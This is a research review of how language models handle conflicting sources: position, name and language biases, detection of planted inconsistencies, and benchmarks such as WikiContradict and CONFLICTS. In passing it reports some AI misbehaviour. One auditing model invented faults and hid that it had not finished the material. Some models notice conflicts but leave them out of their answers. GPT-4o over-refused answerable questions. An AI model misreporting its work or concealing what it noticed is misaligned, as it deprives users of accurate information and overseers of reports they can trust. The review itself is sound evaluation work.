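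This makes the choice of answer more consistent, but it doesn't teach the model to tell the user about the conflict. The tests also use short tables and force the model to choose an answer. Schuster and colleagues acknowledge that removing duplicates before the model reads them would have worked just as well in these tests. Removing duplicates is harder with real documents, which rarely repeat each other word for word and sometimes agree because their authors checked the facts independently.

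### Position and layout

Models differ in which position they favor. In the Xaltruvia experiment's reference layout, Qwen2.5-32B was six to eight times as likely to pick the second or third statement as the first. Llama-3.3-70B was about a fifth as likely to pick the third as the first.

Moving the conflicting statements within a document can reverse which one a model favors. Llama-3.1-8B's odds ratio for the third statement was 0.12 when all three were consecutive at the start of the document, but about 14 when they were near the end, spaced 5% of the document apart. In the second layout, Gemma-2-27B picked the last statement 96% of the time. Qwen2.5-7B chose fairly evenly among the statements in every layout. Kurfalı and Östling list recency among the "strong and consistent biases" in their abstract, but their detailed results show no general recency effect, which they acknowledge when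 discussing those results.

Other experiments also disagree about whether models favour earlier or later evidence. Naphade found that models favour the evidence they see first. According to *Input Order Shapes LLM Semantic Alignment in Multi-Document Summarization* (2025), summaries of several news articles are closest in meaning to the first article. But in *When Text and Numbers Disagree* (2026), Carletti, Phillips and colleagues found that later evidence usually has more influence. These results may all be right, since the models and tasks differ, but a developer can't assume that putting the most reliable document first or last will make the model follow it.

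### The invented names themselves

Llama-3.1-8B favoured some answers over others in the Xaltruvia experiment, even though all three were invented, meaningless names. When it had to name the country's capital, the odds ratios relative to Dralveth were 0.42 for Fyrundell and 0.08 for Zequarith. With everything else equal, it would choose Dralveth 67% of the time, Fyrundell 28% and Zequarith 5%.

The ranking changes with the question. When the same model was asked for Xaltruvia's genus, Fyrundell's share rose to about 68% and Dralveth's fell to 29%. Perhaps Fyrundell looks more like the name of a genus than of a city, but Kurfalı and Östling did not investigate why. The ranking also differs between models. For the capital, Qwen2.5-3B was more likely to pick Zequarith than Dralveth.

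They repeated the experiment on four models with other invented words, and with France, Sweden and Italy as rival winners of the 2025 Eurovision Song Contest. Repeating an answer again made the models more likely to pick it, with odds ratios between about 5 and 56 for five mentions. The names themselves still affected the choice. Llama-3.2-3B, for instance, was only a fifth as likely to pick Italy as France.

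An effect like this could mislead anyone who tests a system with a single pair of names. If the model gives the answer from the more reliable document, it may only be responding to that document's name. Swapping the names and asking again would show whether it is.

### The language of the source

Comparing languages raises the same difficulty. If a model picks John Delcroft from an English article over John Ashwren from a Chinese one, it may favour English, the name Delcroft or the position of that article. Östling and Kurfalı therefore made two versions of each haystack. In the second, the two articles containing the planted sentences swap languages and everything else stays the same. A model that switches to Ashwren when his article is in English has followed the language, while one that answers "Delcroft" both times has based its choice on something else.

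When language decided which answer a model gave, models favored each of the other four languages over Russian at every context length. At 25,000 words, the researchers estimate that the odds of a model choosing English over Russian ranged from 7 to 1 to 38 to 1 across all models and prompt languages.

Poor reading of Russian can't explain the bias against it in the strongest models. In the control haystacks, where both sentences give the same name, the three OpenAI models and Ministral-8B always found it in Russian text. They overlook Russian mainly when a sentence in another language gives a different name. Östling and Kurfalı apply this argument to all their results, which goes too far. Mistral-Nemo and GLM-4-9B often failed to find the Russian name even when no other name conflicted with it, and Yi-1.5-9B almost always failed, so weak retrieval may explain much of their bias.

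At 25,000 words, the models also showed an overall preference for Chinese, although the evidence is weaker when the other language is English or Turkish. The two larger OpenAI models were exceptions. Between English and Chinese, GPT-5.2 chose the English name in 72 comparisons and the Chinese name in 5, and GPT-5-mini chose the English name in 51 and the Chinese name in 5. GPT-5-nano chose the Chinese name in 54 and the English name in 11.

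Nobody has established why the models disfavoured Russian. A bias against unfamiliar alphabets is not a good explanation, because it would affect Chinese as well. Nor is the amount of training data, because several models favoured Turkish over English. Models trained in China and in the West both disfavoured Russian, though the sample includes only three Chinese models.

A model can also answer the same question about the same documents with a different name when asked in a different language. Among the comparisons involving Russian that language decided, GPT-5.2 chose the Russian version 67% of the time when asked in Russian and between 9% and 20% of the time when asked in another language. Cohere's Command-R7B shows little bias overall only because these effects cancel out. It chose the English version in 100% of such comparisons when asked in English and in 31% when asked in Chinese.

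### How often language decides

Östling and Kurfalı's counts do not support their conclusion that factors other than language determine the choice in at least 90% of cases. The highest count at 25,000 words is for GPT-5-mini with English and Russian, where language decided 97 comparisons. Östling and Kurfalı divide this by 1,200, the number of comparisons they give for each language pair.

The total of 1,200 comparisons covers all ten language pairs. Each language pair has 24 of the 240 pairs of swapped haystacks, which gives 120 comparisons across the five prompt languages. Language determined the answer in 97 of the 120 (81%), and in 104 of 120 (87%) at 1,000 words.

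The table applies the same correction to other models at 25,000 words. The percentages are recalculated from the published counts, and Östling and Kurfalı do not give them.

| Model | English chosen over Russian | Russian chosen over English | Decided by language, English and Russian | Decided by language, all ten pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 80 | 6 | 72% | 54% |
| GPT-5-mini | 93 | 4 | 81% | 53% |
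| GPT-5-nano | 19 | 9 | 23% | 40% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 49 | 20 | 58% | 40% |
| Command-R7B | 29 | 31 | 50% | 36% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 53 | 7 | 50% | 33% |
| Yi-1.5-9B | 7 | 0 | 6% | 10% |
| All 12 models | 478 | 110 | 41% | 32% |

Language determined the outcome of about a third of the comparisons across all models and language pairs, and of more than half for GPT-5.2 and GPT-5-mini. Yi's figures are low partly because it often found neither name.

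These percentages are probably somewhat high, because almost any change to a text can change a model's answer when the choice is close. But accidental switches should favour both languages about equally. GPT-5-mini switched in favour of Russian only 4 times, which suggests that accidents account for roughly 8 of its 97 cases. The correction therefore changes the practical conclusion. Language strongly influences which answer some models give, and someone promoting a false claim could exploit this by choosing which language to publish it in.

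### Text, numbers and forecasts from other tools

A written report can also conflict with a set of measurements. Carletti and colleagues tested seven open models, with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters, on invented risk data. In one version, the model receives a patient's risk of deterioration minute by minute, on a scale from 0 to 1, and a written summary that points the other way. It must predict whether the risk at the next minute will be above or below 0.5. They built each case so that only one source pointed to the right answer.

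When nothing indicated which source to trust, the Qwen3 models followed the numbers, Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B leaned towards the text, and Gemma-2-9B was the most balanced. These results show leanings rather than errors, because no reader could have known which source was right.

The researchers then added clues about which source to trust. When timestamps showed that one source was newer, most models followed it fairly reliably. They did worse when the clue was about data quality, either a note that the summary came from partly corrupted data or a series with half its values missing. A developer who adds a warning to a doubtful document therefore can't count on the model to discount it.

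The largest failures occurred when the prompt included a prediction from a simulated forecasting tool. The prompt said that the tool had analysed the same observations, but its prediction was always on the wrong side of 0.5. Some Qwen3 and Gemma models were almost always right when they saw only the observations, yet scored close to zero when the forecast came after them. The false forecast misled Llama and Mistral much less. Putting the observations after the forecast also helped.

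The model had some reason to follow the tool, since the forecast was the only item in the prompt about the exact minute in question and the model could not have known that the researchers had made every forecast wrong. But a near-zero score means that the model followed the forecast despite clear evidence against it almost every time. The prompt also demanded a bare "A" or "B", so the model could not point out that the tool contradicted the measurements. A developer can make up for this by comparing the forecast with the latest readings in ordinary code and showing the user any large discrepancy.

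## What changes when the model is told to look for contradictions

Models report far more contradictions when finding them is the task. OpenAI's GPT-5 found 64% of the errors that experts had planted in long professional documents, and the later GPT-5.5 found 76%. In another test, a much shorter text contained two different names that answered an ordinary question, and GPT-5.2, released between those two models, gave both names in only 37% of its responses. The texts and the amount of reasoning also differed, so these figures don't isolate the effect of the instruction. Two other studies asked the same models both kinds of question and also found a gap.

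### Errors that experts planted in financial documents

Lovering, Ebner and colleagues (2026), in *On Finding Inconsistencies in Documents*, tested 11 models on 375 documents, mostly financial reports and economic analyses, with some non-fiction books. A financial expert had planted one error in each document. Half the documents are longer than 35,000 tokens, slightly more than the longest Cinderfax haystacks, and a quarter are longer than 78,000.

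In one document, the text gives a "free cash" balance of $32,813,163, but the table below it gives $38,813,163. In another, a table gives a school district's total enrolment as 5,155, but its rows add up to 5,208. Some planted errors don't involve two conflicting answers to the same question. The researchers class 108 of the 375 as structural, such as a reference to a table that is about something else.

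The prompt told the model to list every inconsistency in the document, quote the passages involved and explain the problem. GPT-4.1 then judged whether the planted error was on the list. Its verdicts agreed almost perfectly with a human's on a sample of 200 responses.

Recall and precision measure how well a model finds contradictions. Recall is the share of the contradictions in a document that the model finds, and precision is the share of its reports that are correct. A model that flagged every sentence would have perfect recall but very poor precision.

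The table shows recall for the planted errors. The GPT-5.5 figures come from a later article, Kensho's *Can LLMs be trusted to automatically detect inconsistencies within documents?* (2026). Most of the researchers work at Kensho, an AI company that is part of S&P Global.

| Documents | Average length in tokens | Gemma-3-27B | GPT-5 mini | GPT-5 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labour statistics reports | 10,000 | 61% | 80% | 87% | 92% |
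| Reports on planned bond sales | 12,000 | 27% | 53% | 67% | 83% |
| Quarterly company filings | 63,000 | 7% | 47% | 73% | 84% |
| Non-fiction books | 109,000 | 12% | 39% | 52% | 63% |
| Municipal bond disclosures | 123,000 | 8% | 37% | 43% | 60% |
| All | 63,000 | 23% | 51% | 64% | 76% |

The models also reported errors that nobody had planted. Experts graded GPT-5's extra findings in 25 documents of each type and judged 52.5% to be real inconsistencies. The share was higher in 50 computational linguistics papers, where 136 of 196 findings were correct and the papers' authors had missed all 136.

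Only GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro found more than 60% of the planted errors in the original study. The other nine models found between 6% and 53%, so the 60% figure doesn't represent most of the models tested. The 50% precision on natural errors doesn't measure how many of those errors a model missed.

Models found a much smaller share of known natural errors. In 45 financial reports where analysts had found mistakes, the best models found 7% to 11% of those mistakes. Most of them involve sums in long tables, and showing that one exists takes an average of 19 separate passages. In 25 research papers whose authors had corrected an inconsistency in a later version, GPT-5 found that inconsistency in 12.

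In Kensho's *On Finding Inconsistencies in Documents* (2025), experts graded the GPT-5 findings that did not match the one error planted in each document, and judged 53% of them correct. If the planted errors it found are included, a little over 60% of everything GPT-5 reported was correct. A Kensho web page about the study wrongly describes the 53% as the share of findings that match the planted error. GPT-5 averaged 2.6 of the graded findings per document, so at most 38% could have matched.

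The same web page lists inconsistencies that models found in drafts of the paper. For example, Gemini 2.5 Pro found that the "7 to 11 percent" above disagreed with an appendix table, which turned out to be out of date. The researchers later found by hand another mistake that the models had missed in several runs.

### False alarms in shorter documents

Every document in that test contains at least one error, so the test can't show how often a model reports an error in a text that has none. *ContraDoc* (Li, Raheja and Kumar, 2024) provides an older dataset that can. It consists of news articles, stories and Wikipedia articles, 449 with a planted contradiction and 442 without. A language model picked out statements and wrote sentences that contradict them, and people checked the results. The documents are short, averaging about 38 sentences.

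There are eight kinds of contradiction. Some fit the Cinderfax pattern, as when a woman donates a kidney to a stranger in one sentence and to a close friend in another. Others are looser, as when a rescue team searches "worriedly" and then "happily".

*Improved Evidence Extraction and Metrics for Document Inconsistency Detection with LLMs* (Tan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-4o by prompting it to decide whether each document contradicts itself and to quote the sentences responsible. It flagged 76% of the documents with a planted contradiction, but also 40% of those without one. It quoted the planted sentence in only 54% of the contradictory documents, so some of its correct answers relied on the wrong evidence.

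How much a warning is worth depends on how common contradictions are. If a share *b* of documents contain one, and the model flags a share *t* of these and a share *f* of the clean ones, the precision of its warnings is

*b* × *t* / (*b* × *t* + (1 − *b*) × *f*).

About half of the documents in ContraDoc contain a contradiction, and roughly two in three of GPT-4o's warnings are right. If only one document in ten contained a contradiction, fewer than one in five warnings would be right.

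Tan and colleagues also had GPT-4o review its first answer and change it unless it was very confident. The false alarm rate fell from 40% to 14%, while the share of contradictory documents it flagged fell from 76% to 67%. If one document in ten were contradictory, about a third of the warnings would then be right. Their own method deletes the sentences the model has flagged and asks again until the model finds nothing more. This raised the share of planted sentences the model quoted from 54% to 63%, but it then quoted about six sentences per flagged document instead of two. A final filtering step lowered the share to 57%.

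GPT-4o dates from 2024, and newer models probably raise fewer false alarms. GPT-5's precision on much longer and more technical documents suggests this, although the two tests aren't directly comparable.

### Longer texts

Detection gets worse as documents get longer, but the decline is gradual for the best models. Lovering and colleagues estimate that GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each lose 2.6 percentage points of recall for every 10,000 tokens added, after adjusting for document type and error type. Going from 1,000 to 25,000 words adds about 32,000 tokens, which would reduce their recall by about 8 points. Over the same range, GPT-5-nano nearly stopped disclosing contradictions when it answered ordinary questions with the open prompt.

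GPT-5-nano is a much smaller model, so this doesn't prove that disclosure is more sensitive to length than detection is. The estimate is also a correlation, since the longer documents differ from the shorter ones in more than length. In 78 of the 375 documents, none of the seven closed models found the planted error. These documents had a median length of about 76,000 tokens, compared with 27,000 for the rest.

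Giving a model several documents at once can produce a much steeper decline. Parekh, Ravinder and colleagues (2026), in *When Auditors Fabricate*, planted faults in academic papers and asked Gemini 3.0 Pro to find them. It found 50% of the faults when given one paper at a time, 60% in small batches and 2.8% in large ones. With the large batches, it reported invented faults, including a "telepathic squirrel" that appears in none of the papers, and did not report that it had failed to get through the material. Only some of the planted faults were reversals of meaning, which resemble contradictions. The rest were typing errors and absurd insertions unrelated to the surrounding text.

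An error's position in the document also seems to affect whether models catch it. *Are Large Language Models Reliable Reviewers?* (2026) tested error detection in financial documents and found that models missed errors most often in the middle third and did best in the final third.

A document's length is a poor guide to how hard an inconsistency is to find when finding it requires combining several statements, as in a table whose rows don't add up. *Reasoning Models Lose their Way with Long Deduction* (Alnegheimish, Ilieva and Kim) tested eight reasoning models on logic problems that took up to 22 steps to solve. The performance of all eight fell to chance level as the number of steps grew. None of the problems was about contradictions, but the result may help explain why models found so few of the mistakes in long financial tables.

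### Conflicts between languages, or between text and images

Two statements are harder to compare when they are in different languages. For *Mitigating Modal Imbalance in Multimodal Reasoning*, Wu, Kale and Raghunathan (2025) had GPT-4o write pairs of short news paragraphs about invented events. Each pair had one paragraph in English and one in Chinese, which gave different answers to the same question. They then translated the pairs so that both paragraphs were in English or both in Chinese. For a second test, they paired photographs with written descriptions that contradicted them.

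The models pointed out the conflict up to about 90% of the time when both pieces of evidence were of the same kind, but as little as 3% of the time when the kinds differed. Wu and colleagues report the largest drop in detection as 65%. This must mean percentage points, because they also report that the models detected conflicts up to five times as often between two English texts as between an English and a Chinese text, which is a relative drop of 80%.

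The models have trouble noticing conflicts when a context mixes English with Chinese or text with images. They did about as well with two Chinese paragraphs as with two English ones, and they noticed conflicts between two images as easily as between two texts, so neither poor Chinese nor poor vision explains the trouble. In a mixed context, English text has more influence on the model's internal processing than Chinese text, and text has more than images.

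The researchers tested whether this imbalance causes the failures by adding a constant ε to the logarithm of the neglected source's attention. This multiplies its attention by exp(ε) before the model rescales all the shares to add up to one. Detection rose by up to 43 percentage points for conflicts between languages and by 18 points for conflicts between text and images. The context had not changed, so in many of these cases the model could read both sources but gave one too little weight.

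Fine-tuning also helped when each training example contained an instruction in both languages. Putting the same instructions in separate examples made little difference. That may be why Aya-23, a model built for multilingual use, did no better than the others.

These results make it more plausible that mixed languages kept GPT-5.2 from disclosing more of the conflicts in the Cinderfax haystacks.

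### Contradiction as one of several reasons to refuse

A prompt can also mention contradictions without making them the whole task. *RefusalBench* (Muhamed, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025) told models to answer a question from the supplied text or refuse with one of six codes. One code is for contradictory information, such as a text that gives a company's revenue as both $10 million and $12 million. The others cover ambiguity, missing information, false premises, the wrong level of detail and questions that facts can't settle.

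Leading models could answer every question before the researchers altered the text. A refusal counted as correct only if the code was right. Claude Sonnet 4 scored highest with single documents, at 73.0%, but fell to 36.1% with several documents, where DeepSeek-R1 scored highest at 47.4%.

These scores cover all six defects together, so they don't show how often models recognise a contradiction. Models often chose "missing information" when another code was right. That answer would be misleading for a contradiction, because it implies that the documents contain too little information when they actually conflict. Giving a model the option to refuse can also make it too cautious. With single documents, GPT-4o failed to refuse in only 4.3% of the cases where it should have, but it also refused more than 60% of the questions it could have answered.

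### How well people do

People also miss contradictions. Tan and colleagues cite psychological research, including a 1992 study by José Otero and Walter Kintsch, as evidence that readers struggle to spot them in unfamiliar, informative texts, especially when the conflicting statements are far apart.

The financial experts who graded GPT-5's findings often disagreed about what counts as an inconsistency. Two graders working independently agreed on only 58.8% of items and settled the rest by discussion, so some of the study's false alarms are matters of judgement. Experts told Lovering and colleagues that checking the tables in a typical financial report takes about four hours. A model can still save them time even if only half the inconsistencies it reports are real, because a reported inconsistency is usually much easier to verify than to find.

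### The same models, asked and unasked

Wu and colleagues' standard prompt does not ask about conflicts. They tried adding an instruction to report any conflict, and they tried asking whether the paragraphs would give the same answer to the question. Both changes improved the overall detection rate with the same models and texts, which is the clearest evidence that the request itself matters. Conflicts between different kinds of source remained harder to detect.

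Lee, Kum and colleagues (2026), in *Silent Arbitration*, found a larger gap, but with conflicting instructions instead of conflicting facts. They told five small and medium-sized models to adopt two opposing roles at once, such as buyer and seller or risk-seeking and risk-averse adviser, without prioritizing either. When asked directly whether both roles could be satisfied together, the models acknowledged a conflict in 72% of responses. When carrying out ordinary tasks in those roles, they acknowledged one in 22% of responses, hinted at some tension in another 36%, and didn't mention it in 42%.

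In 45% of the task responses, the model followed one role and dropped the other. When the models played both buyer and seller, 62% of the answers that looked like compromises still favoured the buyer.

The 72% may overstate how well the models recognise conflicts, because all eight pairs of roles are opposites, and a model that called any two roles incompatible would score 100%. The 22% may understate their openness, because some of the roles can coexist in practice. An assistant can be both helpful and cautious when answering many questions, so it would have no conflict to report, whereas two news articles that name different original vocalists contradict each other.

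GPT-5's 64% and GPT-5.2's 37% also come from tests that differ in other ways, with opposite effects on the comparison. Finding any inconsistency in a long report is harder because the model doesn't know which facts to compare, whereas a question about the original vocalist of Cinderfax identifies the two sentences to compare. But GPT-5 wrote about 11,000 tokens per document, while GPT-5.2 answered at its lowest reasoning effort.

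It is unclear how much the extra reasoning helps. In one set of results from *Are Large Language Models Reliable Reviewers?*, letting Qwen3-8B reason before answering raised its recall from 25% to 38% and its precision from 14% to 39%. When Muhamed and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4 up to 4,096 tokens for reasoning, its refusal accuracy rose by less than one point.

Together, these results make it unlikely that models leave contradictions out of ordinary answers only because they can't recognise them. They don't show that a model noticed the conflict in any particular case, since it may compare the passages only when asked directly. But Luo and colleagues found that some models flag a conflict more often in their reasoning than in their replies, which suggests that models sometimes notice a conflict and don't mention it. To measure the effect of the request alone, researchers could give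 one model the same Cinderfax haystacks twice at the same reasoning effort, asking once for the vocalist's name and once whether the articles disagree about it. They would also need haystacks in which the articles agree, to count false alarms.

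## Contradictions among real sources

Models leave out real contradictions as well as invented ones. In a 2024 test with pairs of contradictory Wikipedia passages, five models presented both answers even-handedly only 2% to 10% of the time. But the right response depends on why the sources disagree. A good answer can give only the current figure if one page is out of date, but it has to give both sides if researchers dispute whether a diet is safe.

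### How often real sources disagree

Semnani, Burapacheep and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Corpus-Level Knowledge Inconsistencies in Wikipedia with Large Language Models*, estimate that at least 3.3% of the facts in English Wikipedia contradict something else in it (99% confidence interval 1.6% to 5.0%). That would mean tens of millions of facts. They drew 700 facts at random from a copy of the encyclopedia dated 1 November 2024, each a short statement that a reader can check on its own. Their system, CLAIRE, which combines a language model with a search tool, searched the rest of Wikipedia for conflicting passages and flagged 44 of the facts. The researchers confirmed 23 by hand. The true share is probably higher, because CLAIRE can miss contradictions.

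One article gives the architect Lúcio Costa's age in 1936 as 29, but the article about Costa gives his birth date as February 1902, so he was 34. Many contradictions are smaller. In a separate collection of 331 contradictions, more than half involve numbers, and 23% are between numbers, often years, that differ by one.

Liu, Ning and colleagues (2024) built QACC, the dataset in *Open Domain Question Answering with Conflicting Contexts*, from about 1,500 questions that an older collection, AmbigQA, labels as unambiguous. They entered each question into Google and kept the snippets from up to ten results. An annotator then recorded the answer each snippet gave when read alone. For about 25% of the questions, the snippets gave at least two different answers, and for 10% they gave at least three. For example, different results suggested that Kendrick Lamar's first album came out in 2011, in 2003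 or at the end of the 2010s.

The kind of question explains little of the gap between 3.3% and 25%. Semnani and colleagues turned AmbigQA's questions and answers into statements, checked them against Wikipedia, and found that 4.0% contradicted something in it. For questions from the same collection, the conflict rate is therefore about 4% in Wikipedia and 25% in Google results.

Part of the difference comes from having ten results that can disagree with one another. If each result independently had a 2.8% chance of giving a deviant answer, the share of searches with at least one deviant answer would be

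1 − (1 − 0.028)¹⁰ ≈ 25%.

Real search results that conflict are usually more divided than one wrong page among nine right ones. At least half of the results supported the same answer for only 29% of the questions with a conflict.

Liu and colleagues count a conflict whenever different snippets lead to different answers, which they say is a looser definition than contradiction. Snippets can also conflict when the full pages don't. Cattan, Jacovi and colleagues (2025), in *DRAGged into Conflicts*, searched for "When did Toyota first come?" and got snippets with the dates 1933, 1937 and 1955. The full pages showed that these dates belong to different events in the company's history.

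The annotation adds some uncertainty because only one person labelled each question. When one of the researchers rechecked 50 questions, the two sets of judgements about whether a conflict existed had a kappa of 0.615, where 0 is chance-level agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. The 25% is best read as the share of questions for which search results suggest more than one answer. The share with two statements that cannot both be true is probably lower.

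*Auditing Google's AI Overviews and Featured Snippets* (2025) illustrates how much the definition of a contradiction can change the measured rate. It covers 322 searches about baby care and pregnancy for which Google showed both an AI-written summary and a featured passage from a web page. The two were inconsistent in 32.3% of cases, made up of direct contradictions (1.8%), mismatched numbers (18.7%) and other differences (11.8%). The grading guide in *Benchmarking and Training Reward Models for Cross-Source Evidence Grounding in Search Agents* (2026) counts opposing claims and significantly different numbers as conflicts, but not extra detail or different wording.

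### Contradictions that Wikipedia's editors found

In *WikiContradict*, Hou, Pascale and colleagues (2024) tested models on real contradictions that Wikipedia editors had marked with a warning tag. They examined 261 tags, judged 130 of them valid and wrote 253 test cases, each with two passages and a question that the passages answer differently. For instance, three monks know the secret recipe for the liqueur Chartreuse according to one passage, but only two do according to the other.

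In 36% of the cases, a reader has to infer the contradiction. For example, one passage about the sinking of the Lusitania gives the number of survivors. The other gives only the number of people aboard, 1,959, and the number who died, 1,195, so the reader has to work out that 764 survived.

The researchers graded five models' responses to 48 of the cases by hand. A response earned full credit if it gave both answers, indicated that they conflict and favoured neither. It earned partial credit if it gave only one answer, or gave both but favoured one. It earned no credit if it matched neither answer or presented both as true at the same time.

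The table shows how often each model got full credit when given a plain question, and when also instructed to reflect the whole context even if the answer contains contradictions. The last two columns come from a different prompt, which asked directly whether the passages conflict. For the final column, the researchers edited the passages to agree.

| Model | Both answers, plain question | Both answers, with instruction | Recognised a real conflict | Recognised that there was no conflict |
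|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 2% | 21% | 35% | 67% |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 4% | 15% | 4% | 83% |
| Llama-2-70B | 4% | 23% | 77% | 13% |
| Llama-3-70B | 10% | 44% | 77% | 48% |
| GPT-4 | 6% | 10% | 90% | 44% |

With the plain question, each model got full credit for between one and five of its 48 answers. The models answered correctly 83% to 98% of the time when they saw only one of the passages, so poor reading does not explain the low scores. The instruction raised the average full-credit rate from 5% to 23%, but mostly for explicit contradictions. With it, Llama-3-70B got full credit for 60% of those and 18% of the ones that require reasoning.

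These scores understate how often models tell the user that sources disagree, because an answer that gives both numbers of monks and explains why one is more likely to be right earns only partial credit. Hou and colleagues saw such answers particularly often from Mistral-7B.

GPT-4 shows the largest gap, identifying 6% of conflicts when asked for an answer and 90% when asked whether the passages conflict. But it recognised only 44% of the edited pairs, which contain no conflict, as consistent, and it often made up a reason why they disagreed. Part of its 90% therefore reflects a tendency to say yes. The same is true of Llama-2-70B, which hardly ever accepted that two passages agreed.

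Swapping the order of the passages changed most models' scores only slightly. Position had a strong effect in the Xaltruvia experiment, but it may matter less here because the models read only two short passages. Semnani and colleagues note that Wikipedia's editors have since resolved many of the tagged contradictions, but this doesn't affect the test because the models received the saved passages.

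All five models date from 2023 or 2024, so the percentages are a poor guide to current systems. But they provide no evidence that models of that period handled real contradictions better than small models later handled invented ones. The Chartreuse question closely resembles the Cinderfax question. Both ask for a single fact, and neither pair of texts gives a reason to prefer one answer.

### When a good answer mentions the disagreement

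Many real disagreements do come with a reason to prefer one answer. To study such disagreements, Cattan and colleagues built CONFLICTS, a benchmark of 458 search queries with an average of about nine Google results each. They took the queries from existing datasets, including 55 from QACC, and gave annotators long extracts from the pages to avoid the problem with the Toyota snippets. Two annotators sorted each query into one of five types and settled their differences, and a third reviewed the result.

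The researchers also defined how a model should respond to each type. These examples from their data show how much the best response varies:

- No conflict (161 queries). A user asks when the Titanic set sail. One page gives 10 April 1912 and another only April 1912, while a third mentions that the ship anchored off Queenstown on 11 April. The model should answer "10 April 1912" without suggesting any doubt.
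- Complementary information (115). A user asks who has the biggest airport. King Fahd International in Saudi Arabia is the largest by area, and Atlanta's airport is the busiest by passenger numbers. The model should give both and explain the difference, but it shouldn't describe this as a debate.
- Conflicting opinions or research outcomes (115). A user asks whether fasting is beneficial for people with diabetes. One page reports small studies in which it led to weight loss and lower insulin requirements, and another advises people with diabetes against it. The model should report the disagreement and summarise both positions neutrally.
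- Outdated information (62). A user asks how many people have been on the International Space Station. One page has 258 as of May 2022, and another has 279 as of March 2024. The model should answer 279 with its date. It may mention the older figure, but it doesn't have to.
- Misinformation (5). A user asks when season 5 of the series *Prison Break* came out. It premiered on 4 April 2017, but one page gives 30 May, the date of the last episode. The model should answer "4 April 2017" and ignore the wrong page.

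Only the question about fasting requires the model to report a disagreement between sources. A test that rewarded every mention of a second answer would give credit for presenting 258 and 279 as rival claims about the space station, which would confuse the user. Cattan and colleagues count 65% of their queries as conflicting, but the share drops to 40% when complementary information is excluded. They chose queries likely to produce conflicts, so neither figure estimates how common conflicts are in ordinary searches.

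A model can safely leave out the wrong date for *Prison Break* only if it has good grounds for thinking that date wrong. The Cinderfax articles and the Chartreuse passages provide no such grounds. These cases don't fit the misinformation type well, even though one of the statements must be false. They are closer to the type "conflicting opinions or research outcomes", which also covers questions historians haven't settled, such as whether the hot dog's sausage comes from Frankfurt or Vienna. A model should therefore disclose a factual contradiction it cannot resolve, even if nobody would call it a matter of opinion.

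### How well models match the expected response

Cattan and colleagues tested five models on these queries and had Gemini 2.5 Flash judge whether each reply followed the expected behaviour. With an ordinary prompt, 59% to 68% of replies did. When the prompt also named the true type of conflict, the share rose by an average of 24 percentage points, to 88% to 91%.

The table shows results for Gemini 2.5 Flash with reasoning turned on. The researchers combined outdated information and misinformation because both require choosing the right answer.

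| Type of conflict | Ordinary prompt | True type supplied |
|---|---|---|
| No conflict | 78% | 90% |
| Complementary information | 83% | 95% |
| Outdated information or misinformation | 74% | 80% |
| Conflicting opinions or research outcomes | 36% | 88% |

Disputed questions make up only a quarter of the queries but account for about three fifths of this model's overall improvement. The researchers read 40 of its failures and found that its replies to disputed questions gave only one view or strongly favoured one. When sources agreed or were outdated, it often made the opposite mistake and hedged or listed several possible answers. An instruction to mention alternatives more often would help with disputes but could make these other replies worse.

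The models already answered about 90% of the questions that have a correct answer correctly, and supplying the type barely changed that. The improvement therefore came mainly from how they presented the evidence.

Khatri, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Do We Need an LLM to Know Why Sources Conflict?*, found a much smaller benefit from supplying the true conflict type. On 406 of the same queries, it raised Gemini 2.5 Flash's share of acceptable replies from 88% to 95%, a gain of 7.4 points. With Gemini 3.8 Flash as the judge, the gain was 5.7 points. In the original study, Gemini 2.5 Flash without reasoning had gone from 66% to 88%.

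The two studies differ most in their scores without the type, particularly for disputes, where Khatri and colleagues accepted 82% of the replies. Google may have changed the model between the studies, but the grading probably matters more. Both teams used Gemini 2.5 Flash as a judge, with different instructions and examples. Both found that it agreed with people about 90% of the time on a sample of 100, but the people in the two studies may have applied different standards. Neither team showed its judge the search results, so either judge could have missed that a reply left out one side.

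Naming the type of conflict therefore seems to help, but the 24 points depend heavily on how strictly the judge graded. They are also an upper limit for a working system, which would have to predict the type itself and would sometimes get it wrong.

### What real sources make harder to measure

Researchers can change one feature of a text and keep the rest fixed when they use invented names, but real sources differ in several features at once. If a model answers that 258 people have been on the space station, for example, the answer alone doesn't show whether the model learned that figure in training, relied on the website that published it or failed to use the date on the newer page.

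A model that picks one passage over the other may be repeating an answer it learned in training. When Hou and colleagues asked their questions without any passages, the models still gave at least one of the two answers 38% to 60% of the time. WikiContradict also can't show whether models give more weight to better sources, because nearly all its passages come from the same encyclopedia and are about equally credible.

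In QACC, the popularity and the credibility of an answer are hard to separate. When annotators chose between conflicting answers, their most common reason was that the most results supported the one they picked. They also relied on the reputation of the source and their own common sense, and less often on the date. These reasons often support the same answer, because a correct answer tends to appear on many sites, including reputable ones. A model that follows the majority may be making a sensible choice or showing the bias towards repetition that Schuster and colleagues found, and results on QACC don't show which.

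In QACC, GPT-4o-mini's answers exactly matched the annotators' preferred answer for 43% of the questions with a conflict and 54% of those without. The conflicts may not explain the whole gap, because questions that begin with "how" produce conflicts more often and may also be harder to answer. Restricting the model to trusted websites didn't help. Its score for word overlap with the preferred answer fell from 59 to 57 on questions with a conflict and from 70 to 64 on the others.

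The effect of publication dates is hard to isolate, even when researchers can delete them. Khatri and colleagues removed the dates from the search results and asked Gemini 3.8 Flash to identify the type of conflict. Its accuracy fell by less than one point. The researchers suggest that models recognise old pages from their content, including phrases such as "former" and "as of". If so, changing the date on a page would not be enough to test whether a model prefers newer information.

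Search engines also filter what reaches the model. Cattan and colleagues found only five cases of misinformation, and they think this is because Google ranks unreliable pages lower. Their results are therefore little evidence of how models treat deliberately false documents. A company that runs a model on its own files may have no such filter.

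## What reasoning traces and internal activations show about the cause

Small open models can carry information about a contradiction internally while giving the user only one side of it. In one experiment, researchers altered a model's internal activity in 109 cases where it had failed to mention a contradiction, and it then reported the contradiction in 46 of them. Some larger models mention conflicts in their written reasoning but leave them out of their answers. These findings suggest that failure to detect contradictions is probably not the only reason models don't report them. However, the findings come from short texts and don't explain why GPT-5-nano almost stopped reporting contradictions when the text grew to 25,000 words.

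### Four possible causes

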